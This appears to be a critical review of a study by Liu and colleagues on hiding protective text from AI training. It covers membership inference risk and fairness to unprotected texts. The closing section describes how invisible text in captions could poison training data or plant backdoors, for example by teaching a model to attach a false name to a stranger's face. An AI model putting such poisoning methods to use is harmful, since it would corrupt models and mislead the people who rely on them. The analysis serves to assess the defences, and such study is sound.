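Liu and colleagues measured the membership inference risk to unprotected texts when others in the same training set use word splitting. With 5% of texts protected, the risk to the rest was slightly lower than with no protection, which they suggest is because the altered texts discourage overfitting. With 80% protected, the risk to the remaining 20% was higher. They attribute this to the model quickly learning the pattern of the altered texts, which leaves the ordinary ones as outliers.

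Some of the increase may have a simpler cause. Unaltered texts help a model learn the general style of a collection, so it relies less on the details of any one text. Altered texts provide less of this benefit. If the owners of 80% of the texts had withdrawn them, the remaining texts would have lost the benefit too, and people aren't normally blamed for refusing to publish. Liu and colleagues compare protecting texts with leaving them unaltered, so the higher risk doesn't establish that protecting a text harms others more than withholding it.

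Protection could still be unfair in practice. A website owner can install a tool, but this isn't an option for someone whose old posts are on a platform that strips special characters. The person in a photograph often has no control over its caption. If protection became common in a small collection, such as one photography forum, the people left exposed would tend to be those with the least control over their data.

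Liu and colleagues see no fairness problem when less than half of the data is protected. That seems plausible for the open web, where the protected share is tiny. Their evidence is a set of plots for text, with no repeated runs, and they show no equivalent evidence for the 2,700 unprotected captions in the BLIP-2 experiment.

### Other uses of hidden text

The tricks that hide protective filler can also hide an attack. Someone could use page styling to insert an invisible false name in thousands of captions, and a model might then learn to attach that name to a stranger's face. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use invisible changes to poison training data, plant backdoors or damage a model. They reply that a small share of protected text did little harm in their experiments, and that trainers can discard altered texts. But those experiments used protective material and did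 not test the damaging material an attacker would choose.

A trainer who finds hidden text cannot reliably tell whether it is an attack or an owner's protection. Removing all of it is a sensible security measure, but doing so would also strip the owner's protection, even if the trainer didn't intend to.
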